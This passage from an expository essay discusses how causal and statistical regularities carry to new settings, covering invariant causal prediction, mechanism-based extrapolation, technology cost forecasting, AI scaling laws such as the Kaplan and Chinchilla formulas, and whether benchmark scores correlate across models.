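Two sets remain, and only rainfall is in both, so the method correctly identifies rainfall as a cause. Using both predictors gives the most accurate forecast, and that relation is the same in both regions, but it would change if something disturbed spending. If the noise in spending had a variance of 4 in a third region, the slopes there would be 0.8 for rainfall and 0.2 for spending. Giving farmers money to spend would not change a harvest that is already in.

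If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, the method reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the method can report only members of that set.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the differences between environments do not act directly on the outcome. If farmers in the second region also switched to a better seed, the relation between rainfall and harvest would change and the method would discard the right set of predictors. It might then discard every other set too and report nothing, or it might keep a wrong one. An unmeasured common cause, such as temperature, can create the same problem. Peters and colleagues describe a version that allows for some hidden causes, but it is much harder to compute. With 20 predictors,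 even the basic version has over a million sets to check.

The method also needs environments that differ enough. With only one environment, even the empty set passes, so the method identifies no causes. In Peters and colleagues' simulations of 100 scenarios, its rate of false causes was about 5% or less, while every rival method had rates of 40% or more in some scenarios. But the method often misses causes. It was the best at finding exactly the right set in 23 scenarios, while one rival was best in 54.

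This is a stricter test of a robust correlation than recurrence. A correlation can be positive in every country while its slope varies a lot, which suggests that something else is influencing it. But a small study may miss such differences, so a relation that passes the test is not necessarily invariant. It may also fail to hold in an environment that changes something all the earlier ones had in common. Phillips's curve passed an informal version of this test when it fitted the 1950s, before people had come to expect lasting inflation.

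### Carrying a result to another population

Often there are no data from the new conditions, so nobody can test whether the relation holds there. The simplest approach is to assume that it does unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel objects to this in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott points out that this approach makes a result easier to extend when people know less about the two populations, because they then have fewer reasons for doubt.

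Steel proposes comparing mechanisms instead. If researchers know how a chemical causes cancer in rats, they can check whether the same process happens in humans. But critics of animal research argue that this is circular, because researchers would have to know how the chemical acts in humans to know that rats are a good guide, and then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

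He answers that researchers can work out the mechanism in animals and then compare only the stages where the species are likely to differ, without tracing the whole process in humans. The best stage to compare is a late one that every route from cause to effect must pass through, because any important difference earlier on would show up there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on food. It caused liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who ate more of it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers found that rats, mice and humans all begin to process aflatoxin in a similar way. Mice then neutralize the dangerous product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the product binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, and experiments on human cells found the same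 kind. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for humans without giving people aflatoxin.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts that this can work but doubts that it helps much with new policies. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, so the question was whether one had caused the other. A government planning a policy, however, usually wants to predict the effect of something it has never tried. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country. They will work in another only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people use them for fishing. Statistics from a country that has never had free nets can't show what people there would do with them.

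Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do with a net and testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. The answers may be unreliable, but they are evidence about the steps most likely to fail. The most practical lesson from Steel's approach seems to be that knowing even part of a mechanism can help researchers decide what to check before acting. If nobody knows any of the steps, as with smoking and Parkinson's disease, it is hard to know which differences between populations matter.

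Comparing mechanisms may not always be necessary. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) praises Steel's account but suggests that some results can be extended without such a comparison. Russo makes a similar point about randomized trials, whose results doctors routinely apply to new patients without comparing mechanisms. This is safer when the new patients resemble those in the trial.

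### Forecasting a trend that nobody can explain

The future is also a new environment, and a forecaster cannot collect data from it. Technology offers many chances to test how well unexplained trends continue. The best-known trend is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A more general version holds that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

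In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on experience rather than time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the percentage is 20%, a product that costs $100 after the first thousand units will cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because total production often grows at a steady rate too. If it doubles every two years, Wright's law also implies that cost falls 20% every two years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

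They have very different implications for policy, however. If production itself lowers costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them now. If costs fall because of research elsewhere, buying more would do little to lower the price. Lower costs could also be the cause of higher production, since cheaper products sell better. A good forecasting record for either law would not show which of these explanations is true.

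Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the time-based law on 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, beer and solar panels. For each forecast, they picked a past date, took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue. They compared 6,391 such forecasts with actual costs up to 20 years later.

They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year's value is last year's plus the usual change and a random shock. An unexpectedly cheap year therefore lowers all later costs. Fitting a straight line to past data and treating departures from it as temporary would miss this and make distant forecasts look too certain.

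Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term reflects the accumulation of new shocks. The τ²/m term arises because the estimated trend is slightly wrong, and the resulting error grows every year. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the variance) as a multiple of K.

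| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

A short record makes long forecasts much less certain, which matters for young trends such as those in AI. With only a few years of data, K is also uncertain, so the range should be even wider.

The forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and when they allowed for these shocks, the predicted range of errors fitted well. Using more years of data to estimate the trend also improved the forecasts. This is some evidence that the trends were fairly stable, because old data would be misleading if the trends kept changing.

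The solar panel data covered 33 yearly price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The method gives a middle forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents per watt in 2013 money, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. The probability that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, compared with about 1% if shocks were independent.

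This is an impressive result for a method that uses no information about solar panel manufacturing. But Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They made this choice using the whole record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. The test is therefore better evidence about how fast improving technologies continue to improve than about whether a promising technology will keep improving at all. Experts can do badly at this too. For decades, they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

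The same approach can put an error range on other trends if there are enough similar ones to learn from. A forecaster works out the forecasts the method would have made in the past, measures how far off they were at each distance ahead, and widens the range until it contains the right share of actual outcomes. The comparison should include trends that stopped, since leaving them out makes the range too narrow.

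Such a range allows for sudden changes only if they are about as common and as large as those in the past data. A physical limit or a new policy may have no precedent in that data, so the forecaster has to judge its probability separately. If something of this kind has a 2% chance of ending a trend each year, the chance that the trend ends this way within 17 years is 29%.

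## What can be concluded from AI scaling laws?

AI developers extrapolate from an unexplained regularity when they plan a new large language model, a program that learns to predict text. The computing for one leading model costs about $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. So developers first train much smaller models, fit a formula called a *scaling law* to the results, and use it to forecast how well the full-size model will perform.

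Researchers choose how large to make a model and how much text to train it on, much as the investigators in a drug trial choose who gets the drug. If larger models make smaller errors, size is very probably the cause, unless something else changed along with it. In Mill's terms, scaling laws rest on experiment, as the evidence for lithium does, whereas the link between smoking and Parkinson's disease rests on observation. The effect of size is real, but it is unclear why errors follow this particular curve and how far the curve continues.

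### What the formula relates

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

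In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms are *power laws*, so each tenfold increase in N or D shrinks the corresponding term by a fixed proportion.

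The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, which researchers call *compute*, so the second model needs 100 times as much compute as the first. The typical probability it assigns to the right token is 16%, up from 14% for the first model.

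The constants are less certain than their four decimal places suggest. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the exponents as 0.3392 and 0.2849, but also quotes a re-estimate by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who reported minor errors in the original fitting. The re-estimate has E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows the losses predicted by each set of constants.

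| Parameters and tokens | Published, rounded | Published, four places | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Hoffmann's team used models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters. At 1 billion, well within that range, the last two columns agree to two decimal places, even though their values of B differ by a factor of five. At 700 billion they differ by 0.08, which is most of the improvement of about 0.11 that the published constants imply between 70 and 700 billion. The published formula also gives the 700-billion-parameter model a slightly lower loss than the re-estimate allows for any model. So two fits to essentially the same data can agree closely within the range of the observations and still disagree about how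 much improvement is left.

Developers also use the formula to divide a fixed amount of compute between size and data. If they add 1% more parameters, they can afford about 1% fewer tokens. The best split is the one where the loss saved by extra parameters just equals the loss added by the missing tokens, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The best model size N therefore grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). This exponent is 0.46 using the published constants to four decimal places and 0.51 using the re-estimate. Hoffmann's team also estimated it in other ways and settled on about 0.50, which means model size and data should grow equally fast.

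### Two clean laws with different slopes

That advice contradicted an earlier scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had also found clean power laws, but in theirs the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's law gives about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's gives about 3.2 times as much of each. For 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan's law gives 155 times the parameters and Hoffmann's gives 32 times.

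Kaplan's law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla on far more data per parameter, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

Both laws fitted their own experiments well, so nobody could tell from the quality of the fit which one to follow. In 2024, two groups explained most of the difference between the laws.

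Pearce and Song traced much of the discrepancy to how the teams counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left embeddings out, while Hoffmann's team included them. By Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings make up only about 0.3% of a 70-billion-parameter model, but half of the total when the rest of the model has about 10 million parameters and more than 80% when it has 1 million. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, so the omission mattered for the smaller ones.

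To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate results for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then counted the parameters in Kaplan's way. The fitted exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. The true relation in that range is not a power law, but a power law can approximate it over a limited range. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 without them.

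In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up in stages. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs. The table shows their results on one of two datasets. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

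| Set-up | Exponent | Parameters for ten times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Kaplan's | 0.835 | 6.8 times | 0.999 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 5.1 times | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 4.0 times | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay as well | 0.571 | 3.7 times | 0.998 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 3.1 times | 0.997 |

(The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team had originally found 0.88 and then corrected it for the amount of text processed in each training step.)

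The first correction adds the compute used by the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out. This omission understates the compute of small models much more than that of large ones.

The second correction concerns the *learning rate*, which determines how much the model changes at each training step. Developers raise it gradually during a warm-up period. Kaplan's warm-up lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. For small models, that was at least as much text as they should have had in total, so they needed extra data to finish the warm-up. This made the best amount of data look too high at low compute budgets. As budgets rose, the best amount of data therefore seemed to grow more slowly than it really did, and the best model size seemed to grow faster.

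Hoffmann's team had suspected a different feature, the way the learning rate falls towards the end of training. When Porian and colleagues corrected this decay, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. Most of the remaining gap closed when they tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each model size, even with no decay.

All five set-ups have an R² above 0.99, and any laboratory that copied one of them would probably have found the same slope. The warm-up was a shared bias. It was the same length for every model but harmed the small ones more, so some of the apparent effect of size was due to the warm-up. The finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow held across both teams' methods, but how fast the best size should grow depended on conditions that nobody had thought to vary.

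Tuning matters even more than the 2024 papers suggested. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. No scaling law was visible when the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size. A rough one appeared with 64, and it was accurate with 256. Small models are harder to tune, as only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries the same small number of settings at every size will therefore leave its small models furthest from their best loss. Lourie's team also found that different ways of counting parameters made little difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, because Lourie's team tested how well the formula forecasts loss, not how it divides the compute.

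### Why would loss follow a power law?

According to the most common explanation, the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill adds 1/k^1.3 to the loss until the model learns it. If a model has room for n skills and learns the most common ones first, the loss from all the others is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3. A model with room for ten times as many skills then has about half the remaining loss. Any exponent is possible, depending on how quickly skills become rare.

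This reproduces the shape of the curve but doesn't predict its slope, because nobody has a list of the skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the slope from two measurable quantities. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. It falls as 1/n^c for tokens that are n apart. The second is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. Given n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to 1/n^h.

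With D tokens of training data, random error in an estimated correlation is about 1/√D. A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than that error, so it can use earlier tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)). Putting this distance into the second relation gives

excess loss ∝ 1/D^(h/(2c))

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, h is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times the data should let the model use text 3.7 times as far back, which should reduce the excess loss by 35%. For WikiText, the predicted exponent is 0.141. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models, two well-known designs, and the measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the uncertainty over most of the range.

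This result is impressive because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any number to fit the curve of loss against data. Their measurements did depend partly on the models. There are far too many possible phrases to calculate h by counting them, so they estimated it from the errors of trained models. But they used how those errors change with the length of the preceding text to predict how the loss changes with the amount of training data, and that prediction could have failed.

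The tests were also small. They covered distances of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether this holds at industrial scale.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose almost the opposite explanation. They argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of datasets and designs, and that only the constants in front change. Their loss formula has three parts besides the minimum:

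- The first part comes from the model's limited width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent a token. Models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Researchers call this *superposition*. The resulting loss is proportional to 1/width.
- The second comes from limited depth, the number of layers. Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so this loss is proportional to 1/depth.
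- The third comes from limited training. As a model becomes confident in its predictions, the function that turns its outputs into probabilities produces weaker and weaker corrections. This loss falls with the cube root of training time, and in practice with the cube root of the amount of data.

The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth. If developers widen and deepen a model in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so the first two parts together fall as 1/N^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to Hoffmann's 0.34 for size. The predicted exponent for data is also 1/3, which lies between the published 0.28 and the re-estimated 0.37.

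Liu and Gore checked the formula against three families of models, including eight public ones with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It fitted well, but they left out models with too little training, to which the theory should not apply. They also say that the eight public models are weaker evidence for the width and depth parts of the formula, and they call universality a hypothesis that needs more work. A good fit with exponents of 1/3 is also limited evidence when slightly different exponents would fit about as well.

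The two theories disagree about how much data helps. Ten times the data removes 54% of the data-related loss if the exponent is 1/3, but only 28% if it is 0.141. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's exponents describe early training and theirs describe later training. This is plausible, but testing it would require training models for a long time on datasets with clearly different statistics and checking whether the slopes differ. Cagnetta's two datasets don't settle this, because their predicted exponents differ by only about one and a half times the combined standard error.

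The explanation also affects what developers should do when they run out of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the amount of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens, less than the 14 trillion in the larger example above. If models improve because new data reveal ever weaker correlations, a shortage of new text is a serious obstacle. Liu and Gore think that the number of steps is mainly what limits training, and that developers could therefore keep reducing the loss by reusing text that is good and varied enough. The fitted formula alone can't show which explanation is right, because in the usual experiments every additional step also uses new text.

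No explanation of scaling laws has been established for the largest models, although there are now several specific candidates. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list scaling laws alongside the empirical laws of Kepler and Boyle, and expect a theory to follow. They point out that researchers can record every parameter of a neural network at every step, so the difficulty is complexity rather than hidden information. Scaling laws are in roughly the position of Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines before Bohr explained it, except that the constants measured for language models differ between laboratories, while hydrogen's was the same everywhere.

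### Does lower loss make a model more useful?

People usually want a low loss so that the model will do well on *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions or writing working code. Forecasting how well it will do on such a task requires a second regularity that connects the loss to performance on the task.

The second regularity is much less reliable than the first. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, as the loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

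The 39% figure applies only to those tasks and models, and some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. A set of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another, where the questions had fewer answer choices. A set of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared in the study with a wider range.

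Measuring the loss on different text can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a set of questions about short passages, RedPajama seemed to be the better training data when they measured the loss on web text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on code.

Part of the problem is how people score answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 30% to a wrong one. If further training raises the right answer to 25%, the loss on that answer falls from 2.3 to 1.4, but the model still chooses the wrong one. At 35%, it gets the question right. The score can therefore stay flat and then jump, even though the probabilities improve smoothly.

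*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) measured the loss on the correct answers, instead of the score, for more than 6,000 saved models from different stages of training. Among models trained on the same data, those with the same general loss also had nearly the same loss on the downstream tasks. This was true across model sizes and training settings, and even for two very different designs, Llama and Mamba. Changing the training data shifted the whole relation between the two losses. On one set of difficult science questions, the Mamba models' loss on the correct answers fell smoothly even though they never scored better than guessing.

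Lourie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in actual scores when they compared two versions of a standard design on several easier tasks. With the training data fixed, models with equal loss got similar scores regardless of version. They conclude that researchers trying to improve a model's design can compare losses and trust that the ranking carries over to abilities. But they excluded comparisons between datasets, and the models in this test had at most 134 million parameters.

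These results are compatible with the unreliable trends in the 2025 paper. If models with equal losses have equal abilities, a developer can tell which of two designs will reach a given ability with less compute. The developer still doesn't know how capable a model will be at a loss nobody has reached, because the curve relating ability to loss may bend or jump there.

Average loss also leaves out useful information. A model that improves slightly on every token can have the same average loss as one that improves a lot on only a few. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens and the scores during the first fifth of training. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though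 it used the true future losses. A version of the network that had only the earlier scores also did better than the usual method on nine of ten standard groups of tasks. The usual method's error was around four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on models like those it had been fitted to.

### How far to rely on a scaling law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a fair summary of the official view, describes scaling laws as predictable relationships that have held while model size grew a millionfold, and as useful guidance for investment. But it calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and says they may break down with more compute or data than anyone has used so far. It also warns that they predict technical measures rather than value to users. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although the model had improved in line with the scaling laws.

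The evidence is strongest for predicting loss within one training recipe, meaning the same data, the same design and settings tuned equally well at every size. Researchers have deliberately varied model size and the amount of data, and the results are regular enough to forecast the loss of models not yet trained. Lourie's 2026 law was fitted to models with up to 34 million parameters and gave accurate forecasts for models with up to 268 million. Developers can make such forecasts without knowing the mechanism, but they have to check the recipe, because changing the data or tuning the small models badly may produce a different law that fits just as well.

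Extrapolating to a larger scale is reasonable for about one order of magnitude and becomes less reliable with each further one. When Lourie's team fitted the same formula to separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mostly because their estimates of the minimum loss varied widely. Assumptions about the minimum can also change which of two designs looks better at large scale. One of the designs the team compared was better at every size they tested, but if each design has its own minimum loss, the fitted curves eventually cross and the other becomes better, whereas they never cross if both have the same minimum. The team sensibly chose the design that was better near the data.

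A curve may also bend beyond the data. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible formula that allows for such bends, and reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than with Hoffmann's formula. But a fitted formula can predict a bend only if it has left some trace in the data. Someone planning a model 100 times larger than any before it should therefore expect the loss to fall, treat the predicted value as more uncertain than the fit suggests, and test the forecast on models of intermediate size before paying for the largest one.

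Scaling laws are much weaker evidence for forecasts of a model's abilities. They support the expectation that a model with a lower loss will do better on most tasks, if the training data are similar. They don't support predictions of the date or model size at which a particular ability will appear, unless researchers have shown that this ability follows a regular curve in models of the same kind. Some abilities also depend on how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models abruptly got better at when people prompted them to work step by step.

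Hoffmann's formula also covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. According to the same report, recent improvements have increasingly come from later stages of training and from giving models more compute while they work on an answer. A developer could therefore forecast the loss correctly and still be badly wrong about what the finished system can do.

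## What do correlations between AI test scores show?

Developers learn what a finished AI system can do by testing it on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. No benchmark covers everything people will use a system for, so anyone who relies on benchmark scores assumes that they correlate, across models, with performance on new data, on other tasks and in real use.

### Accuracy on the line

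Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, seemed at first to support this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to the neural networks of the time. They measured each model's accuracy on unseen images from the same collection as its training images, and on images that differed in some way, such as photos from cameras in other places.

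Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted images, but by a predictable amount. When the team plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell close to a line. (They first stretched both scales so that 50% became 0, 84% became 1 and 97.7% became 2, because percentages bunch up near 100.)

| Familiar images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos in 10 categories | New set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
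| ImageNet, a large photo collection | New set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it less data moved it along the line but not off it. Existing theory could not explain this, because it only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, which allows a wide band of results rather than a line.

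Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. They trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals, then tested them on slides from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar slides scored from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. The linear trend also failed to hold when the team added a certain kind of random noise to photos, and when they divided the wildlife photos differently. They offered a simple mathematical model that explained the exception caused by noise, but no general explanation.

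Developers can sometimes detect such failures without an explanation. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) looks at how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. Agreement followed almost the same line as accuracy where the accuracy line was tight, and was similarly scattered where it was loose. A hospital could therefore check whether the correlation is likely to hold for its own slides before paying experts to label them. But the check relies on a second regularity, which the researchers also found by observation.

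### When better scores predict worse results

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that can reverse the correlation. Some of the training labels have to be wrong, the images have to contain many features irrelevant to the task, and the model has to fit its training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the image. This may do little harm on familiar images, but it reduces accuracy when those details change.

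Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its score for an image is above zero, and a familiar image scores 2. In a new setting, each irrelevant feature the model uses lowers the score by 0.1. If it uses ten of them, the score falls to 1 and the answer is still right, but if it uses thirty, the score falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for simple linear models. When a shift tends to move scores toward the opposite answer, the probability of an error has a lower bound that rises with the number of irrelevant features the model uses.

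They also trained over 400 models on satellite images, after corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 and making certain objects more common in certain regions. Among models that had memorised all their labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on shifted ones. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorised the bad labels. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because the same error rate meant more wrong labels to memorise.

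Few real datasets have so many wrong labels, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. Unlike a list of exceptions, though, it gives developers something to check. They can look for labelling errors and see whether the model has memorised them.

More recent work suggests that reversals are common within test sets whose overall results follow the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Relying on grass improves accuracy on most photos but reduces it on photos of cows elsewhere. Suppose model A gets 80% of ordinary photos right and model B gets 90%, but on photos with misleading backgrounds A gets 60% and B gets 50%. In a test set with 600 ordinary photos and 400 misleading ones, B still scores higher overall, by 74% to 72%.

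In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for exceptions to the line. They found groups of images, sometimes containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A search for images that break a pattern will always find some, but groups this large, whose images have something recognisable in common, are harder to dismiss. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* adds that many popular test sets leave out the kinds of change that would make misleading cues harmful. The line may therefore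 partly reflect which tests researchers chose.

For language models, rewording benchmark questions is a mild version of the same test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed the scores of 34 models but largely preserved their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found the same on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but the order changed more on two other benchmarks. As with images, average scores can stay steady while results on single questions change a lot. In *Position* (2025), which tested seven small models, rewording a question typically changed a model's chance of getting it right by 10 to 50 percentage points.

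### One factor behind many benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Language models show the same pattern more strongly.

Researchers measure it by looking for a single factor, roughly a weighted average of the scores, that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In one common method, if k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the factor's share of the variation is

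(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.875, the share is 90%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would still be 20%.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human tests. The difference between 75% and 90% means little because the studies used different samples, benchmarks and statistical methods.

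Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024, as developers began to build models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the factor's share on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Release period | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

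Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small to confirm a change. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first factor would typically explain about 60% of the variance by chance. The decline could also come from comparing models that are more alike. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's ability and some noise specific to that benchmark. If the standard deviation of ability is three times that of the noise, two benchmarks correlate at 0.9. If the two standard deviations are equal in a later group, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the benchmarks measure what they did before. Scores near 100% have a similar effect, because they leave little variation to analyse. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first factor still explained more than 90% of the variance.

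Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain after removing the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks then turn negative, and all ten average −0.24. But the method itself produces an average of about −0.25, because subtracting roughly the same average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero. The two pairs that stay clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

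### What makes the scores rise together?

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across models from different years, much as Venetian sea levels correlate with British bread prices because both rose over time. Krakauer tested how much this matters by removing the trend over time from each benchmark. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains only a small part of the pattern.

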